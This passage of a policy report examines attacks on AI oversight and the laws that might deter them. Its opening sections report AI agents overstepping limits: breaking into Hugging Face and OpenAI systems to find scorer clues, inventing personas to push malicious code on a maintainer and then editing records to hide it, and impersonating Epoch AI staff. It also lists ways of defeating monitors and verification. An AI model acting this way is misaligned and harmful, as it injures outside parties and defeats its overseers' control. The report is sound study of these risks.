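OpenAI's monitoring failed without any known attack on it. According to Forlini, the company's systems did not alert the researchers running the test. The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July and then faded, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and first found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July.

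Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope, or how agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI has said that this compromise continued after 13 July. The agents had already gained administrator rights over an internal system that supplied them with software, so they attacked OpenAI's systems as well as launching attacks from them.

The investigators' account is detailed and credible. They had about 1,300 of the agents' records and nearly all of the messages on the board. This was too much to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The main figures are probably sound, because the investigators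 could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but the descriptions of what agents intended are less certain. Any tendency of the model to deceive would affect both the incident and the investigation, which shows how a common-cause failure could arise in AI oversight.

### Agents at the UK AI Security Institute

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents went beyond their instructions at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluator. They were trying to complete a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

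In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the human maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

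Agents often explore the closed environment in which a test takes place, but in these runs none tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. This is only partly reassuring, because they may have had no reason to attack their evaluator. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get through the company's internal systems to reach the outside world.

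The two incidents had some causes in common. AISI had set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the misbehavior. In both incidents, agents left messages that other agents found and used.

AISI discovered the problem much faster than OpenAI did. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its machines. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time, though one might have caught the first harmful act. AISI itself made the incident public and plans an independent review by METR, but for now the statement that no agent attacked its systems is based on its own investigation.

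Such an incident can harm an evaluator that nobody has attacked. When a government institute's tests send false identities and malicious code into the world, its critics gain an argument that a developer could use to limit an evaluator's access. The argument would have some basis, because AISI had switched off the models' built-in filters, as evaluators often do to find out what a model can do.

In a third incident, in October 2026, AI agents in another group's alignment evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI ability, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events involving a company called Trajectory Labs, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. This incident resembles the AISI case more than the thefts, because the agents were part of a test and no criminal appears to have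 directed them.

### Spying on AI policy experts

The clearest sign of state-aligned interest in this field concerns people who shape AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a group the security company calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In July 2026 the group sent emails impersonating prominent economists and AI experts, including Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science office. The emails invited people to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page.

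*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) also describes a February attempt in which the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee. It asked an analyst at a US think tank for comments on the military's use of Claude, which was then fiercely debated in public. The pretext was well chosen, because an analyst would expect questions on the subject and would probably be pleased to hear from the company.

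Proofpoint did not name the targets but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. The latest campaign had fewer than ten targets, and Proofpoint thinks the choice of them suggests the hackers were interested in US policymaking and not just in stealing technology. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university research centre. Engler found the email slightly odd, asked others in the field and learned that Parker had not sent it. Such an approach is plausible in a small field where people know each other, but they can also easily check whether it is real.

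Proofpoint based its attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which matches what Chinese intelligence is known to want. It did not directly link the emails to the Chinese government, which has long denied cyberespionage. Proofpoint did not report any account takeovers. The campaign is decent evidence that someone with interests close to China's wants to know what US policy experts are thinking, but it did not interfere with an AI evaluator's work.

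### No known sabotage

The motives in these cases differ more than the methods do. The table gives the most likely motive in each of the main ones.

| Motive | Cases | Why the attackers chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI models at someone else's expense | METR in March; probably Braintrust | They could get at its keys |
| Money, possibly through access to frontier models | METR in May | Evaluators have access that is not for sale |
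| Passwords and keys for reaching further victims | Trivy; LiteLLM; guardrails-ai | Many organisations run the software |
| Passing a test | OpenAI's agents in July | The agents expected to find clues about the scorer |
| Completing an assigned task | Agents at AISI | Outsiders seemed useful for solving the task |
| Intelligence about policy | TA419 | The targets knew about US plans for AI |

Only OpenAI's agents set out to defeat a check because it was a check, and they did so in the company's own test. The human attackers wanted what they could reach through an evaluator or tool. Disabling it would have hurt most of them, because a broken scanner attracts attention and a gateway that is down can't collect keys.

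The absence of known sabotage is weak evidence that none has happened. Theft tends to leave traces, such as a jump in usage or a password that turns up in the wrong place, and even so the thief at METR went unnoticed for three weeks. Someone who made a monitor miss one kind of behaviour would leave no such trace. The Triton hackers gave themselves away mainly through mistakes in their code. AI companies and evaluators may also have had incidents they never made public.

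A more encouraging explanation is that someone who wants to misuse an AI model has usually had easier options than attacking its oversight, such as stealing a key or wording a request to slip past the guardrail. Disabling a monitor becomes worthwhile only when it is the main obstacle to a harm that would benefit the attacker, and few AI systems have relied on a monitor to that extent so far. If so, attackers will have more reason to target monitors as companies give agents more power and rely on monitors to restrain them.

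They would not need new skills. For about two hours in May, TeamPCP could distribute any code it chose inside a working AI guardrail, and it used that access to steal passwords.

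## Would a state attack a rival's AI oversight?

There is no public evidence that a state has sabotaged a rival's AI oversight. The TA419 hackers, whose interests seem close to China's, spied on policy experts and apparently went no further. To judge whether a state would do more, we have to rely on its incentives, strategists' arguments and attacks against comparable targets. These suggest that theft is the most likely attack in peacetime, and that sabotage becomes likely mainly when a state is breaking an agreement or already at war.

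### What a state could gain

A state might attack oversight to slow a rival's project. If a developer has to finish its safety tests before releasing a model, disrupting the evaluator delays the release. But a government that fears losing a race can waive the tests, so such an attack works best against a rival that keeps to its own rules.

A state has a stronger reason to attack oversight specifically if it wants to hide a breach of an agreement. If two states agree to limit the training of advanced AI and one cheats, it only has to blind the inspectors until the training ends. Much of their equipment is on its territory, so it could remove that equipment without hacking anything, as Iran did when it openly removed nuclear inspectors' cameras.

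A state could also steal access to a model through an evaluator. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a leading US model if it wanted to. A state that can steal from the developer directly doesn't need to go through an evaluator. But as developers improve their security, a small evaluator with access to the same models becomes the easier target.

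Finally, a state that exports AI gains if buyers distrust a rival's systems, so it might leak embarrassing test results or show that a guardrail fails. Some attacks on computing already aim to damage reputations. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists reputational harm to America's Gulf allies among Iran's aims in striking data centres.

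Deniability makes such attacks more tempting. Scott Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) that sabotage of an AI system can pass for a software defect. His real-world example is Russia's hacking of Ukraine's power grid, which was not an attack on AI. But his argument is plausible, because the engineers at the Saudi plant looked for a fault and missed the Triton intruders.

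### What would hold it back

A state that disabled the monitor on a rival's most advanced AI system, but left the system running, could itself be harmed, because national borders would not contain an AI that escaped human control. This risk deters only leaders who believe an AI could escape, and they may believe that about a rival's system long before they believe it about their own.

An attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Nobody would expect one over an attack on an evaluator, but it is unclear what response a rival should expect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear US posture a significant gap. It recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals a model or attacks AI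 infrastructure.

An attacker would also lose information. If a rival's monitor works and its findings are believable, those findings can reassure other states that the rival has its AI systems under control and is keeping its promises. A state whose spies can read the findings has even more reason to leave the monitor alone.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for sabotage between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

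1. A state makes a bid for superintelligence, most plausibly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and improve much faster than before.
2. Its rivals conclude that they lose either way. If the state keeps control of the result, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.
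4. Each state expects this, so it either does not make the bid or negotiates limits first.

Under the proposal, the major powers, chiefly the United States and China, would carry out the sabotage. They would target the training of the model and the facilities behind it. The proposal does not call for attacks on evaluators or monitors. It asks states to agree on which steps count as escalation, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish threatening projects from sites that only run consumer services. States could later add inspections by AI and off-switches that rivals control jointly.

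Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, which makes it a form of deterrence by denial. They argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the developer loses the project anyway.

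### The critics and the replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China would draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line can be drawn at the recursion, and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. The US has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a rival watching from outside may be unable to tell a company whose AI does most of the research from one whose AI does all of it.

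Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025. States would also have reason to understate their progress, and a spy who learns how far a rival has got may steal the work too.

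A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has started a recursion. Spies would detect 80% of real ones, and would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Only about 30% of alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not started a recursion. If a trusted monitor cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 81% of alarms would be correct. Disabling such a monitor would therefore make a mistaken war more likely, even if the attacker only wanted to cause delay.

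Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes ways to improve visibility. They are right that the problem is general, but they also say states will not rush to set up verification without a strong reason. The threats might therefore come years before the monitoring that would make them safer.

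Researchers also disagree about whether the threat would be believed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Oscar Delaney breaks the question into premises in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He puts the first, which depends on China recognising how decisive a US lead could become, at about 70%, and China would still have to decide to act. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because preparing for it already takes up that state's time and money.

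Mazarr's most serious objection to MAIM is that it would make war more likely. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near paranoia. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants states to promise not to attack, then disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience.

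MAIM would leave oversight exposed to sabotage wherever it shares a building with the AI project, while hiding data centres would make them harder to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that a race to superintelligence would frighten rivals into considering sabotage. Their argument that the threat of sabotage would calm those rivals is weaker, because it depends on monitoring that does not yet exist.

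### Could sabotage spare the safety systems?

Attacks on commercial data centres have already shown that attackers have little control over what they break. On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed direct drone strikes on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third site, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of deliberate military attacks on commercial data centres.

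Iranian media said the Bahrain attack was meant to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public information on whether any military used these sites. The strikes did affect civilians, who lost access to banking and delivery apps.

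Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that should not all fail together. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. This was a common-cause failure, because the zones were far enough apart to keep a fire from disabling more than one, but not far enough apart to protect them from a war. Amazon's Bahrain operation was reportedly hit again around the start of April, and in July Iran claimed to have destroyed its main site there with cruise missiles. By September Amazon could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of the Emirati zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*,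 reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

Nobody has reported that these strikes disabled an AI monitor. But a monitor that is itself an AI model needs the same kind of chips as the system it watches, and the company may well run both in one building. Just Security's lawyers think a physical strike is unlikely to damage one server without affecting those around it. An attacker could also force the servers to shut down by disabling their cooling.

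Partial damage is more dangerous than losing everything at once, because an AI system without electricity does nothing. The table below compares these cases, based on reasoning about how such systems work rather than on records of past attacks.

| What the sabotage disables | The AI system | Its oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site, with no copy elsewhere | Stops | Stops, but there is nothing left to watch |
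| The whole site, with a copy elsewhere | Restarts at another site | May restart later, or without its earlier logs |
| The connection between the AI and its monitor | Keeps running if the monitor fails open | Cannot see the AI |
| The training process, covertly | Keeps learning, but not what its developer intended | Earlier test results may no longer apply |

The last case fits the covert sabotage near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder, below open attack. Engineers who find their model behaving strangely would not know whether a rival had tampered with it or it had developed goals of its own. A state that chooses covert sabotage as the cautious option could therefore make loss of control more likely.

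A developer could move its monitor to another site, but the connection between the two sites would then become a weak point. After an attack, a developer might rush to catch up, cut its testing, or move to a secret site that outside evaluators cannot visit. So an attacker could try to spare the safety systems but could not count on succeeding.

### Entanglement

Nuclear strategists have studied a similar problem. James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term "entanglement" for the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems, especially where one system serves both purposes. An attack meant to disrupt one use of such a system can easily look like an attack on the other. Acton (2018) warned in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten the satellites, radars and communications that nuclear forces also rely on.

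He describes two ways this could start a nuclear war that nobody intended. A state may take an attack on its warning systems as preparation for a nuclear strike. Or it may fear that it is losing the means to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act while it still can. In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov write that politicians and military experts underestimate the danger because they assume escalation would be deliberate.

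In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two radar sites that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Satellite images showed damage to the first, at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later a drone targeted the second, near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian military activity. A US official disputed that and said the US was concerned that Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under threat. Russia's published nuclear policy at the time included attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

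Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit its radars. That is mildly reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. It would have had much more reason if the drones had been American. Whatever Ukraine's purpose was, it did little to calm Washington, even though Washington was on Ukraine's side.

AI oversight could become entangled in the same way. If one data centre ran both a military's AI and the monitor for a developer's most advanced model, an enemy that attacked it only to disrupt the military AI would also disable the monitor. The developer's government might conclude that the enemy wanted the model to run out of control or was hiding its own bid for control. Acton's second danger also has a parallel, because a government losing its means of shutting down an AI system may feel it has to act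 while it still can.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Both supporters and critics of MAIM want states to verify what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using chips with built-in controls to assure states that a rival's AI work will not upset the balance of power or undermine their nuclear deterrents. Most of these methods need the cooperation of the state under inspection, which could withdraw it.

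| Method | What it depends on | How the inspected state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on chips' location | Chips that respond to signals | Disconnect them or report a fault |
| Chips with built-in controls | Parts that resist tampering while in the state's hands | Tamper with them, given enough time |
| Inspection by AI | The site's power, and complete records | Withhold records or supply false ones |
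| Human inspectors | Visas, entry and safety | Refuse, delay or threaten them |
| Jointly controlled off-switch | A working link to the data centre | Cut the link or move the work elsewhere |
| Satellites and spying | Signs visible from outside | Conceal the work |

Only satellites and spying need no permission, and they reveal the least about what the chips are computing.

One well-known scheme shows how much depends on small concessions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. If a state uses a fraction f of its chips for forbidden training, and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the forbidden chips is

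1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are in forbidden use, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But chips break, so the agreement has to allow for some that inspectors cannot read. If the state may declare 1% of its chips broken and choose which ones, it can choose exactly those in forbidden use, and the inspectors' chance falls to zero however many others they check. An agreement could treat every unreadable chip as a suspected breach, but it would then accuse honest states over ordinary faults.

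A third country could exploit the same ambiguity by disabling the inspection equipment, because each party to the agreement might then blame the other. Iran and the nuclear inspectors had a similar dispute after the sabotage at Karaj.

### When is an attack more likely?

The conditions below are inferences from these incentives and cases.

Sabotage seems most likely between states that are already fighting. Iran struck the data centres while the US and Israel were bombing it, so the threat of retaliation was a much weaker deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and such a war would involve the two leading AI powers.

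Fear of permanent defeat also makes an attack more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how rivals who expect the US to use powerful AI to threaten their survival may be tempted to start a preventive conflict. A state that is far behind has the least to lose, because it has no advanced AI of its own to protect. Its main target would probably be the rival's computing hardware, and oversight would be disrupted because it is housed in the same building.

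In peacetime, a state has the strongest motive to attack the oversight itself when it is breaking an agreement it has signed. It would probably do so on its own territory, where it can refuse entry or blame a technical fault. A state is more likely to steal from a foreign evaluator than to sabotage it, because the thief benefits from the evaluator's continued work.

Rival states are more likely to refrain from attacking a monitor when both fear losing control of AI and both use the monitor's findings. Separating the monitor from military systems would also help, because an attacker could then hit military computing without damaging the monitor, and would struggle to pass off an attack on the monitor as an accident.

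## What laws and norms protect oversight systems, and do they deter?

No treaty specifically forbids attacks on AI oversight. Ordinary criminal law covers much of what thieves have done to evaluators and security tools so far, but it can rarely be used against a foreign government. But governments have accepted limits on attacking other things people depend on, and the rules on hospitals are the oldest and most detailed.

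### How a hospital loses its protection

The first Geneva Convention, in 1864, covered only wounded soldiers and those who treated them. Later treaties extended the protection to civilians. Warring parties must now "respect and protect" medical facilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2025), explains that respecting a hospital means not attacking it, otherwise interfering with its work or using it for military purposes. Protecting it means taking practical steps to keep it running, such as stopping looters. The rules also apply to hacking. CCDCOE's *Protection of medical units during armed conflict*, a guide from a NATO-backed research centre, explains how.

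Gillard (2026) points out in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a legal study for Chatham House, that the special protection of medical facilities has limits, though people often describe it as absolute. It covers only facilities that belong to a warring party, or that a warring party has authorised and still controls. Other clinics have the same protection as any civilian building. A hospital can also lose its special protection, and an army must complete five steps to attack it lawfully.

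1. Someone uses the hospital, outside its humanitarian work, for "acts harmful to the enemy". Storing weapons, sheltering able-bodied fighters and observing enemy troops all count. Treating wounded fighters does not, and neither does posting guards with light weapons.
2. The other side gives a warning that is specific enough for someone to investigate, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate.
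3. The harmful acts continue anyway. The hospital now loses its special protection but keeps that of an ordinary civilian building.
4. The hospital, or part of it, has become a military objective. This means that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying or capturing it would bring a definite advantage.
5. The expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with that advantage, and the attacker takes care to limit it.

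A hospital can fail the third step and still not be a lawful target. Fighters in a tunnel who tap the electricity of the hospital above are harming their enemy, but Gillard thinks this probably does not make any part of the hospital a military objective. Even if part of a hospital has become a military objective, Gillard expects only a very limited operation to be lawful, because patients may die and the whole area may lose its medical care.

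The warning matters because suspicions can be wrong. After a battle, many wounded fighters may arrive at a hospital with their phones, and an enemy tracking the signals could mistake the building for a communications post. A warning can also give the hospital a chance to fix a real problem. In Yemen, one side told a medical organisation that fighters had gathered near its hospital, and the managers persuaded the fighters to move.

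### How armies use the exception

Gillard found it extremely difficult to identify any warnings in recent conflicts. No warnings were reported before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen or Myanmar, and the warnings Israel made public in Gaza did not describe the alleged misuse clearly enough. Some military manuals waive the warning when troops are under fire from a hospital, although the treaties contain no such waiver. Accusations of misuse are far more common than warnings. They sometimes come only after the attack, and no independent body checks them.

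The Israeli strikes on Nasser Hospital in southern Gaza show how hard such accusations are to judge. The strikes, in August 2025, killed at least 20 people, including five journalists. In *Ban All Attacks on Hospitals*, Cullinan (2025) described a seminar where the researcher Maarten van der Heijden reviewed Israel's explanations. The prime minister called the attack a mistake, while the military said Hamas had a camera at the hospital and later published pictures of six people it said were Hamas fighters. Using a hospital to observe troops can be an act harmful to the enemy, but the law would normally still have required a warning before an attack.

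In January 2026 MSF suspended its non-urgent work at the same hospital after its staff saw masked armed men, arrests of patients and what appeared to be a movement of weapons. It resumed that work in April, after the authorities restricted the entry of weapons and armed men. These events show that misuse happens and that accusations of it should be properly checked, but they do not justify the strikes five months earlier.

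### Should hospitals ever be lawful targets?

Neve Gordon, a professor of international law at Queen Mary University of London, told the seminar that all attacks on hospitals should be illegal, and that if ten fighters are inside one, the army should wait until they come out. Gordon argued that the exception has in effect replaced the rule in Gaza, because Israel can claim that almost any building stands above a tunnel. Tarak Bach-Baouab of MSF complained that armies once had to work through something like a checklist before attacking a hospital, but now the hospital's staff have to prove that nobody is misusing it.

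Gloria Gaggioli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, defended the exception. If hospitals were off limits whatever happened inside them, fighters would have a strong incentive to move in. Soldiers under fire from a hospital would also probably ignore a rule against shooting back. *The notion of "acts harmful to the enemy" under international humanitarian law* (2020) treats the exception as a balance between patients' needs and military necessity.

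Gaggioli's argument is strong, but it supports a narrower exception than the one armies tend to claim. It justifies returning fire at a gunman on a hospital roof much better than it justifies bombing a ward because there are weapons in the basement. The written law already draws roughly that distinction, but the attacker alone decides whether the facts fit the exception.

Gillard would therefore keep the law and change who checks the facts. A neutral party would investigate accusations while there was still time to prevent an attack, and commanders would have direct contact with hospital managers. Armies might also require a more senior officer to approve any operation likely to damage a hospital. *Attacks on the medical mission*, by MSF's legal director (Maon, 2026), similarly asks states to interpret the existing rules in good faith. Gillard's proposal seems the most promising, but it depends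 on finding a neutral party that all sides will accept, which Gillard admits is the hard part.

### Response teams, satellites and nuclear sites

Other rules protect things that resemble AI oversight more closely in some respects.

| Rule | What the states undertook | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN norm on emergency response teams (2015) | Not to harm the systems of another state's authorised computer emergency response teams, and not to use such teams for malicious activity abroad | Voluntary |
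| Non-interference clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means used to check compliance, and not to impede them by deliberate concealment | Binding on the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, until the US withdrew in 2002 |
| India–Pakistan agreement (signed 1988) | Not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else to, and to exchange lists of them every year | Binding since 1991 |

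Computer emergency response teams help organisations deal with cyberattacks. A UN group of government experts agreed 11 norms in 2015, one of which protects these teams. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* gives that norm's full wording. Global Partners Digital (2019), a digital rights organisation, notes that the 11 norms are concrete about what states should do, though not binding.

It is hard to judge how well states have followed the norm. In early 2024, hackers got into two systems at CISA, the US agency that does this work, through flaws in software from the company Ivanti. Suspected Chinese spies had been exploiting the same flaws, but CISA did not publicly name the intruders. Even if a state was responsible, it may not have broken the norm, because spying on a system does not obviously "harm" it. The same ambiguity would arise if a rival state copied an AI evaluator's files.

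The norm's most useful feature is that it both protects response teams and forbids governments to use them for hacking. A government that used its team to hack others would give them a reason to treat every response team as a threat. Trust in the teams can also break down without an attack on them. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the international association of response teams suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

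The satellite clause has a better record. Both the United States and the Soviet Union developed weapons that could attack satellites, but neither is known to have destroyed any of the other's reconnaissance satellites. The treaty also provided for a joint commission where each side could raise suspicions privately. Such suspicions could easily be wrong. In 1975, intense infrared light over the Soviet Union affected American early-warning satellites, and press reports suggested a laser attack, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from gas pipeline fires.

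Concealment caused more trouble. In the 1980s the US accused the Soviet Union of encrypting missile-test data to make a later agreement harder to verify. But the satellites still spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the 1972 treaty. Later treaties, including New START, repeated the non-interference clause, but the clause lasts only as long as the treaty containing it. New START, the last treaty to limit both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

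India and Pakistan have kept their agreement through the Kargil war of 1999, several crises and four days of fighting in May 2025. On 1 January 2026 they exchanged their lists of nuclear sites for the 35th year in a row. During the 2025 fighting, rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

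It is unclear how much of this restraint is due to the agreement. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and fallout from a damaged reactor could drift back over the border, so both had good reason to hold back anyway. The agreement also doesn't provide for inspections. It may help mainly by making each side's intentions clearer in a crisis, when a government might otherwise expect an attack on its reactors and act first.

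### Why attackers of hospitals go unpunished

UN Security Council Resolution 2286 restated the existing law on medical care in war but set up no body to enforce it. The Council also said it intended to give peacekeepers a role in keeping medical care safe where appropriate, but Gillard found that by June 2026 this had never happened. In *States should uphold and strengthen the protection of medical care*, the heads of the ICRC, WHO and MSF blame the worsening situation on "a failure of political will", not on the law. The research project RIAH (2026) likewise reported that governments rarely use the legal and diplomatic tools they already have.

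The International Criminal Court (ICC) has examined attacks on medical facilities in detail only once, in the trial of the Congolese militia commander Bosco Ntaganda. It convicted him in 2019 of crimes that included an attack on a health centre and the looting of a hospital. Ukrainian prosecutors are investigating Russian strikes on hospitals in Kherson and Kyiv. Global Issues quoted a WHO official as saying that none of the attacks recorded since 2018 had entered the accountability system, which was probably a slight exaggeration given these investigations. But the investigations may not lead to punishment, particularly when the suspects are in Russia.

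Several obstacles protect attackers.

- Contested facts. A prosecutor has to establish who fired, whether they meant to hit the hospital and whether it had lost its protection. If the attacker was aiming at something nearby, the prosecutor has to prove that the expected harm was clearly excessive, which is notoriously difficult.
- Vetoes. Syria had not joined the ICC, so the court needed a referral from the Security Council to investigate the war there. In May 2014, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for one, and Russia and China vetoed it. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on children and armed conflict listed Israel, Myanmar, Russia, Sudan and Syria for repeated attacks on hospitals or threats to people connected with them. Of the five, only Sudan's conflict was subject to a Council sanctions regime that covered such violations.
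- Lack of access. After the US strike on its hospital in Kunduz, MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that investigates breaches of the laws of war. The commission needed the consent of the US and Afghanistan and did not get it.
- Delay. Ntaganda's conviction came more than 16 years after the crimes. If an attacker cares 10% less about a punishment for each year it lies ahead, one that is 16 years away has less than a fifth of its full deterrent effect (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

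These obstacles only partly explain why prosecutions are rare. Gillard notes that murdering a nurse or looting an ambulance is plainly a crime, yet courts rarely deal with those cases either. Prosecutors have not made attacks on medical care a priority.

Delay would help someone who attacks AI oversight even more, because the attack may only have to work for a few weeks.

### Would there be more attacks without the law?

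The number of attacks cannot by itself show that the law has failed, because nobody can count the attacks that armies decided against. Suppose armies struck 400 hospitals in a hypothetical year. The law prevented 1,600 attacks if they would have struck 2,000 without it, but none if they would have struck 400 anyway.

Research on whether the laws of war restrain states is mixed. In a 2006 study of wars between states, Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco found no evidence that states which had joined the main treaties killed fewer civilians than other states. In a 2007 study, James Morrow found that treaties made a difference in some circumstances. They worked better when both sides had ratified them, which made each side's conduct depend more on the other's. Democracies also behaved better once they had ratified. Neither study was specifically about hospitals.

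Individual cases also show signs of restraint. The US changed its targeting procedures after Kunduz, which an army indifferent to the law would have had little reason to do. Governments accused of bombing hospitals usually deny it or offer a legal excuse, so they evidently expect admitting it to harm them in some way. This is weaker evidence, because excuses are easy to make.

The law probably restrains armies that care about their reputation or their allies' opinion, but it does little against a government that has decided to destroy hospitals. Each side could retaliate in kind if the other violated the satellite clause or the India–Pakistan agreement. Hospitals often lack that protection, as in Syria, where the rebels had no air force.

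### What would a norm for AI oversight have to specify?

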